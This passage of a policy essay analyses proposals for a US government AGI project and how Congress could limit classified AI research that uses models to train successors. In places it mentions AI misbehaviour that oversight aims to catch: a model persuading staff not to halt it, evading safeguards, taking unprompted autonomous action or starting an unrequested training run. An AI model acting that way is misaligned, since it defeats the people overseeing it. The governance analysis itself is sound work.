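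Harris and Harris have little faith in such an agreement. None of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they cite Russia's violations of the treaty on medium-range missiles. They would accept technical controls inside chips that made trust unnecessary, but those controls were years away. An agreement would therefore depend on verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that an inspector in a data center would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from forbidden ones. She seems closer to the truth, because companies train their best models in the same kind of buildings that run their chatbots.

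Some of the danger of war would exist even without a government project. A private laboratory close to superintelligence would alarm Beijing, particularly if Beijing expected Washington to take over the technology. A government project would make it clear that Washington intended to control the technology, and sabotaging Chinese laboratories would also invite retaliation.

The best argument for a state project is that it could better protect against theft and sabotage. A special forces veteran told Harris and Harris how someone could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months with equipment costing $20,000 to $30,000. Teams studying whether existing sites could be upgraded to resist spies from hostile states had tentatively concluded that they could not. Intelligence agencies know the methods of attack far better than companies do. But the government could protect several companies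 without owning any of them, and merging them would leave the country with one target.

Supporters also claim that a single project would be free from commercial pressure. Companies have a strong incentive to apply a quick fix to a misbehaving model and then release it. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor would ignore it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic acted on that worry in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead.

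A state project would replace some of the commercial pressure on developers with pressure from rival states. Aschenbrenner imagines its leaders deciding whether to delay a training run by three months for safety just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Some commercial pressure would remain under Harris and Harris's funding plan, because investors would still be waiting for profits.

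Both supporters and opponents of a single government project cite the danger of concentrated power. Aschenbrenner fears that the head of a private laboratory could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. He trusts that courts, elections, and generals who refuse illegal orders would restrain the state. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could become more powerful than any leader in history.

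Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several and finds it very unclear which is better. Forethought guesses that centralizing would be worse because it would concentrate power. Having fewer developers would, however, reduce the chance of an accident. Forethought recommends improving whichever arrangement emerges rather than pushing for a single project.

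In the displacement test, these arguments concern how dangerous a unit of state work ($h_s$) is compared with a unit of company work ($h_c$). Better security lowers $h_s$, while secrecy, offensive operations and rivalry with China raise it. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the arguments do not justify assuming that state research is several times more dangerous. The danger could depend more on how the project was organized than on who owned it.

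### What the safeguards would demand of automated research

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is wise. Drawing on interviews with experts, she asks how to make one less dangerous and proposes seven safeguards. Their combined effect is clearest if the project wants to use an existing model to help design a larger successor:

1. The technical team must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that this use of the model is safe. A civilian board of technical experts votes on it, and approval needs a supermajority. The board can approve some research uses and refuse others.
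2. The board must also approve a plan for automated research. The plan sets red lines on how much authority AI systems may have and a hard limit on how much they may speed up the work.
3. If the model needs more data, computing power or access to other systems, the team has to make another safety case.
4. The team must make a safety case before training the successor, and again after the main training run, before refining it.
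5. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. A longer pause needs approval from more senior people, and the president can order one directly. The person who carries out a halt stays away from the model, so that it cannot talk them out of it.

These rules would forbid AI systems from training their successors autonomously, since people would approve every main step. They combine human sign-off, the mildest of the civilian limits, with a speed limit. They are stricter than SB 53 or the European rules, which let a company judge its own risks.

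Hastings-Woodhouse bases the speed limit on the need for supervision. If AI made research 30 times faster, she reasons, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. In that case, a project with 200 reviewers at normal speed would need 6,000. She does not say where the limit should be. Aschenbrenner expects AI researchers working far faster than people to produce a decade of progress in a year, a tenfold speed-up, so his project could easily conflict with her limit.

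Other safeguards would help outsiders and senior officials learn of problems early. Teams would report at fixed intervals, whenever training grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Staff could dissent anonymously through a representative. An internal auditor would test the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

Two more safeguards deal with rival countries. One division would track foreign progress and plan for crises, including a coup by people inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate it from the teams building AI, so that nobody exaggerated Chinese progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought wrong estimates of German and Soviet work had made them less cautious. A national laboratory would develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the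 project's leaders decided they should stop.

These safeguards depend heavily on Congress, which would have to make the board's decisions binding by statute. Otherwise the board could end up merely advisory, like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The larger problem is that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following her rules would probably have to pause. Officials who had created the project to beat China would then have a strong motive to waive the rules.

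### Espionage and China, not limits on companies

The commission based its case on competition with China, which it described as "neck and neck" with the United States in key technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that countries quick to exploit new technology can often shift the balance of power. The proposals do not give limits on companies as a reason for a government project.

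Aschenbrenner argues for a government project on the grounds of Chinese espionage, the danger of leaving superintelligence under a chief executive's command, safety, and the race with authoritarian states. He discusses regulation only to say that it would be too slow when the situation was changing every week. In his account, the state steps in because limits on companies would not be enough.

Harris and Harris come closest to describing displacement. A former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit told them that if legislators knew how badly spies had compromised one laboratory, many would want to "shut this all down". He meant moving the riskiest research out of companies with poor security. A researcher at a frontier laboratory had earlier urged Harris and Harris to recommend nationalization. In both cases the reason was weak security. A law could address this by requiring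 laboratories to protect their models, which would remove one of the better arguments for a government takeover.

All three proposals appeared before the EU's duties on general-purpose models or California's SB 53 took effect. The main federal rule on frontier developers had been President Biden's 2023 order, which required them to report large training runs but did not stop any. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The demand for a state project therefore belongs to $S_0$ in the displacement test.

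A strict limit could give supporters of a government project a new argument. Anyone who thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war would resist a pause that bound only American companies, and might ask for an exempt government project to keep working. But Aschenbrenner thinks the West might need to slow down and "spend some of our lead" on safety, and he favors a government project partly because he expects competing laboratories to struggle to agree on a delay by themselves.

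## Extending limits to classified programs through US defence law

Congress would fund any project of that kind, and it can attach conditions to the money even when the work is secret. It does so every year in the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets policy and spending ceilings for the Pentagon and for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) list it in *The NDAA* among the few bills that Congress has to pass each year, so it is the most likely place for a limit on state AI programs. Members of Congress proposed at least eight sets of rules on military AI in 2026. Most concern how the armed forces use AI, and few address how an agency or its contractor trains a new model.

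### Tools that work on secret programs

Courts presume that a general word like "person" excludes the federal government, so Congress usually binds an agency by naming it, as in "the Secretary of Defense shall". Congress can also add other tools, which differ in how much they reveal and whether they can stop an activity.

| Tool | What it can see | Can it stop a project? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on a named department | Whatever the department records while complying | Only if the duty is a prohibition or an approval |
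| Ban on spending | Budgets and accounts, including classified ones | Yes, if someone recognizes that the ban covers the project |
| Report with a classified annex | What the department chooses to put in it | No |
| Notice of a special access program | That a very secret program exists, with its purpose and cost | No, but Congress hears before it starts |
| Inspector general | Most records and sites, unless the secretary blocks the inquiry | No |
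| Cleared outside board | Whatever its statute opens to it | Only if its statute says so |
| Protected disclosure by staff | What the employee has seen | No, but it can set off the others |

A spending ban is the strongest of these because an official who knowingly violates it commits a crime, though nobody appears to have gone to prison for that. Congress has used one against secret research, and no American law comes closer to a limit on classified AI research. That ban, passed in 1993, barred the Energy Department from research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons. It applied to the weapons laboratories and their contractors. Congress repealed it ten years later at the request of officials who complained that it discouraged scientists from exploring ideas.

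A ban aimed at one office can also fail. In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that parts of it had continued under other names at a research unit housed at the NSA, because the classified part of the same budget allowed it. This is a documented case of a limit moving research into a more secret program, although the limit applied to the Pentagon and not to a company.

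Special access programs are classified programs with extra restrictions on who may know of them. The Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees at least 30 days before starting one, which it need not do for an ordinary classified contract, and it reports on existing programs every year. For the most sensitive programs, the defence secretary can waive the normal reports and tell only each committee's chair and senior minority member.

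The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and question staff, but the secretary may forbid an inquiry into intelligence matters or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Congress must then be told. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The security-cleared board that inspects nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations.

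Federal law protects a defense contractor's employees who tell Congress or an inspector general about lawbreaking or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety. Separate rules cover the intelligence agencies. In 2019, those rules did not stop the acting director of national intelligence from withholding a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president after consulting the Justice Department. Congress learned of the complaint from the inspector general. An engineer who thought a lawful training run was reckless would have little protection under any of these rules. A law forbidding such runs would also protect people who reported them, because they would be reporting lawbreaking.

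### What the 2026 act requires

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems" (bill text quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). Its mandate includes systems that approach AGI, and guardrails to keep people making the decisions. The committee could recommend that no Pentagon program let a model train its successor without approval, though Congress did not tell it to consider that question.

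The committee has little power. Its members are officials, and it doesn't have to include outsiders. It must meet once a quarter, but Congress gave it no staff or money. Its report is due on January 31, 2027, and it dissolves at the end of that year. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the deadline was April 1. They worry that busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the hard disagreements. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked for a staff briefing in March, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest that even one or two persistent members of Congress could keep the Pentagon's attention on the committee.

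Section 1533 requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, but it makes assessments mandatory only for "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year, and it exempts systems used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation. A model that a few cleared engineers used to build its successor would be excluded on both counts. Basumallik and colleagues think these exclusions may describe "the frontier of DOD's own AI development". The first assessments are not due until January 2028.

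Two other sections are useful mainly as models. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and its expected length, with a classified annex if needed. Section 1513 requires security standards for AI contractors but also requires the Pentagon to weigh them against the drawbacks of slowing development. Hegseth's January memorandum suggests officials would favor speed: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

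### Nuclear launch, lethal force and surveillance

The bills of 2026 grew largely out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and cover much the same subjects. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, less than three weeks after the ban on the company. According to a summary on congress.wiki (2026), the act would forbid AI control of a nuclear launch, bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and forbid autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight.

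The secretary of defense could waive the rule on lethal force for up to a year and then renew the waiver. He would have to do this personally and in writing, with evidence that the system's error rate was no higher than a human's. He would also have to notify Congress within five days, in an unclassified notice that could have a classified annex. Since the number of renewals is not capped, a secretary could keep the waiver in place indefinitely, and the notices would mainly keep Congress informed.

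On June 8 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the leading Democrats on defense spending and armed services, introduced the bill that went furthest. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted it into the draft of the 2027 act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not from choosing targets. Commanders would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Systems would need a way for operators to intervene, a manual fail-safe and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

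The draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association finds it less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and would rely for testing on an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

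A state security program could comply with all of this and still train any model. The approval process in Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closer to limiting development. It would require two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve a system before formal development begins, and would require another approval before fielding. But the bill covers only weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets, so it would not apply to a model that designs other models.

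The 2027 act was unfinished at the start of December 2026. A motion to take up the Senate bill failed on July 14 with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version that month, and staff began merging the two in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no floor vote before December and raised the possibility of a veto. Its list of major disputes includes total spending, Iran and shipbuilding but not AI, which could mean that the Coons–Reed language is safe or that few people are watching it. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that the committee leaders were still working on the bill. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout*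 (2026), and could start again with his own text if the leaders fail to finish.

### Texts that touch development

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026) is the only one of these texts that would ban funding for self-improving AI. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, wrote it and filed it in June with the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments get a vote. Filing an amendment does not make it House policy or law.

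The amendment would bar the Pentagon from spending money to procure, develop, deploy or operate certain advanced systems, including any system that can "recursively and materially enhance its own capabilities" without a person authorizing each enhancement. Foushee defines a "material capability enhancement" as a modification that significantly raises a system's scores on established benchmarks or gives it new functions. The definition excludes routine work that does not materially change what the system can do, including ordinary fine-tuning and the automated tuning of training settings. The secretary could exclude other standard processes by regulation.

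Her definition, like the Sanders–Casar bill's warning sign about self-modification, may not cover a successor trained from scratch. But the amendment defines an AI system broadly enough to include a "service", and a company that swaps a better model into a service has arguably modified it. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could accept either reading.

The amendment is also very broad. It applies to systems trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, and covers those that could enhance themselves without authorization through foreseeable use or modification. Many leading models can already write training code and launch a run if someone gives them the machines. Read literally, the ban might stop the Pentagon from buying any of them, which is a reason to doubt that Congress would pass it as written. But the amendment also preserves the secretary's authority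 to conduct "lawful foreign intelligence activities", and the NSA would cite that phrase to claim an exemption.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, relies on reporting instead in her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It covers contracts for developing and training models as well as for supplying them. Contractors would have seven days to report "materially concerning model behavior", which includes "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems". The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. This would give Congress a statutory route to learn about automated AI research at defense contractors, which no present law provides.

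The bill has two gaps. The contractor has to report only behavior it had not already disclosed to the Pentagon, so a project the Pentagon ordered would not trigger a report. The bill also requires senior approval only before "operational deployment", a term that excludes testing and experimentation in a controlled environment. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* reported that Gillibrand planned to offer her proposals as amendments to the 2027 act.

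In October she joined Banks on a narrower bill, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more would disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, and any past evasion of safeguards or unprompted autonomous action. Every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate. This suits research that changes quickly, because a company could not rely on a single report filed at signing. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, which is also the companies' customer.

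Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, filed an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across many domains, including "self-improvement". The Pentagon would sort such systems into tiers, partly by whether they can do research that produces more powerful AI. A limit would need a definition like this, but Harrigan would use it for planning and intelligence instead. He would also have the Pentagon assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to build AGI, and consider borrowing from the rules for nuclear secrets to stop the technology from spreading. His stated concern, like that of the federal commission that proposed a government project in 2024, is competition with China.

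The administration has also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At rough industry prices, that would buy most of a one-gigawatt data center and supply much of the computing power that a state program now lacks. The request was part of a $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass on a party-line vote, but Defense Daily reported in late November that the package had hit a dead end. Congress can limit a state program by declining to fund its computing infrastructure.

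### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 24, 2024, directed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test frontier models if their developers agreed. One ability to be tested was automating the development of other dangerous models, so the memorandum treated models training their successors as something to measure in companies' products.

An accompanying framework bound the national-security agencies themselves. It prohibited some uses, such as removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and human oversight for other high-impact uses. Agencies' chief AI officers could waive the safeguards for a particular system. The framework sorted AI by use, so a model used only to train another model would have been hard to categorise.

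In June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The 2024 framework, then less than two years old, presumably lapsed with Biden's memorandum, though agencies may have kept parts of it in their internal rules.

### One classified contract, step by step

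Suppose a Pentagon research office pays a frontier developer to train a successor to the developer's current model for classified work. The current model does most of the research, proposing design changes, running thousands of small experiments, and writing the training code. Engineers agree on the goals at the start and review results weekly. The final training run uses $10^{26}$ operations.

The research office that wrote the contract would know about the project. If the Pentagon makes it a special access program, it must tell the four defense committees 30 days before the program begins, or only their leaders if the secretary waives the reports. If it is an ordinary classified contract, Congress gets no specific notice, though the project may appear in the classified budget within a larger line for AI prototypes. California would receive nothing about the project if the contract's secrecy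 terms conflicted with SB 53. The Steering Committee would learn of it only if a member happened to know.

Gillibrand's bill would change this less than one might expect, because the Pentagon already knew about the automated research it had ordered. The company would have to report only what the Pentagon had not been told, such as the model starting a training run that nobody asked for. If the company and the Pentagon each took seven days to report, the committees might hear about it two weeks later.

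The research office may inspect the program, as may the inspector general and the Government Accountability Office if the Pentagon lets their staff in. A Pentagon security agency checks locks, networks and personnel at cleared facilities, but not experiments. Cleared committee staff can ask for briefings. Finding inspectors with the right expertise is harder. To learn whether people or models made the main decisions, an inspector would have to read the experiment logs and know what a normal week of AI research looks like. Most people who can do that work for the company, and few of them would have clearances.

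The president and the defence secretary can stop a classified program at once, and so can the contracting office if the agreement includes a stop-work clause. The company can refuse to continue, though Anthropic's experience suggests that refusing might harm the company. An inspector general can only object. Congress can pass a law or withhold the next year's funding, but either takes months. A lawsuit would fail, since an outsider who does not know about a program cannot show that it caused harm.

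Under Foushee's amendment, the spending would be unlawful if the system enhanced itself without authorization. A project manager's signature before the final run would probably satisfy that condition for the successor system, and perhaps nobody would need to sign for the thousands of experiments that improved it. The amendment would then work like a human sign-off rule for companies and would not restrict automated AI research. It does not require the person who signs to be independent of the project or to tell anyone.

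### Secrecy, waivers and dependence on the agencies

Officials object that every extra person who knows about a program is another possible leak. However, a limit on AI research could be enforced with fairly routine facts: the size of the run, who approved it, what share of the work was automated and what the safety tests found. Congressional committees have received special access notices for decades, and those describe weapons in more detail than this. A stronger objection is that an agency determined to hide something will not send the notice. Placing a duty to report on the contractor as well would help, because the company's lawyers and engineers would also be breaking the law if they hid the work.

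Presidents often sign defense bills while claiming a constitutional right to disregard parts that intrude on their powers as commander in chief. But the Constitution also gives Congress control of spending and the power to make rules for the armed forces. The weapons laboratories worked under the low-yield research ban for ten years.

Waivers are a more practical worry. Since INS v. Chadha (1983), Congress has not been able to cancel an executive decision by a simple vote, so to end a waiver it must pass a law that the president can veto. Congress can avoid this by writing waivers that expire after, say, 90 days unless a new statute extends them. The president then has to persuade Congress to keep a waiver in force.

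The most serious objection is that the committees know mainly what the agencies tell them. In 2014 the Central Intelligence Agency's own inspector general found that its officers had improperly searched agency-supplied computers that Senate staff were using to investigate its treatment of prisoners. Members of the defense committees also tend to want the weapons they oversee, as the joint committee on atomic energy did. The majorities that take over in January have promised a great deal of oversight, but the topics listed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) are mostly companies, chips, data centers and surveillance. Congress can partly answer this objection by arranging to hear from several sources that do not share a boss, so that hiding a program takes more than one official's decision.

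### What a clause for state programs would need

A clause that covered the worked example would have to combine pieces that now sit in different bills:

1. It names the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. Most of the 2026 texts bind only the Pentagon. That takes in the NSA but not the Central Intelligence Agency or, for most purposes, the weapons laboratories, and the case of Total Information Awareness shows where work goes when only one office is closed to it.
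2. It covers contractors, and provides that neither a contract nor a priority order excuses them.
3. It defines the regulated act as using AI systems to do most of the work of designing or training a more capable model, whether or not the new model counts as the same system. There is no exclusion for research-only systems and no minimum number of users.
4. It requires a named official outside the project to approve each large run beforehand, as Schiff would for weapons.
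5. It forbids spending on runs without that approval.
6. It makes the contractor and the agency each notify the committees within days, separately.
7. It creates a cleared technical board with a right to logs and computing records, and with the power to suspend a run. Civilian inspectors have suspended the Army's work on dangerous pathogens, so such a power over a military laboratory would not be new.
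8. It protects employees and contractors who report a violation, including those in intelligence programs.

Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers, to add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. If the next defense act applied equivalent rules to the agencies, both sets of rules could take effect together, and a company would have less to gain from moving its research under a classified contract.

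None of this would reassure Beijing, which cannot read a classified annex and has no reason to trust a board of Americans with security clearances. A rival state needs evidence it can observe for itself. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for this, but later treaties did. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can cover sensitive equipment during an inspection while inspectors check the point in dispute. Under New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

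The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an equivalent for AI in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights they held, and their owner would keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights arose. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check their records against the declared runs, while governments tracked chip sales to prevent large hidden stockpiles. Inspectors would not need to know what a model was for, but security agencies would resist letting a foreigner handle any chip that had held a classified model. Caroline Zier, who works on national security strategy at OpenAI, warned in November that Washington should watch what it gets "in return for what you are sharing" in any talks with China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits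 on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

How often inspectors must visit depends on how many chips a government could hide. If $N$ hidden chips each manage $f$ useful operations a second, they reach a limit of $T$ operations after

$$t = \frac{T}{N f}.$$

Ten thousand chips, each running at $10^{15}$ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach $10^{26}$ operations. They would draw roughly 20 megawatts, no more than a large factory. Inspections twice a year could miss such a run, while quarterly inspections would probably catch it in progress if the inspectors knew where to look.

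Inspectors could check a ceiling on computing this way, but not whether a person approved the main steps, because approval leaves no trace in a model's weights and a government could forge the paperwork. Each country would therefore have to enforce the approval rule, which matters most for keeping people in charge of the research, on its own agencies. A treaty would limit what inspectors can count, such as the size of clusters and runs, but it would leave out small experiments, the part of AI research that is easiest to automate and hide.
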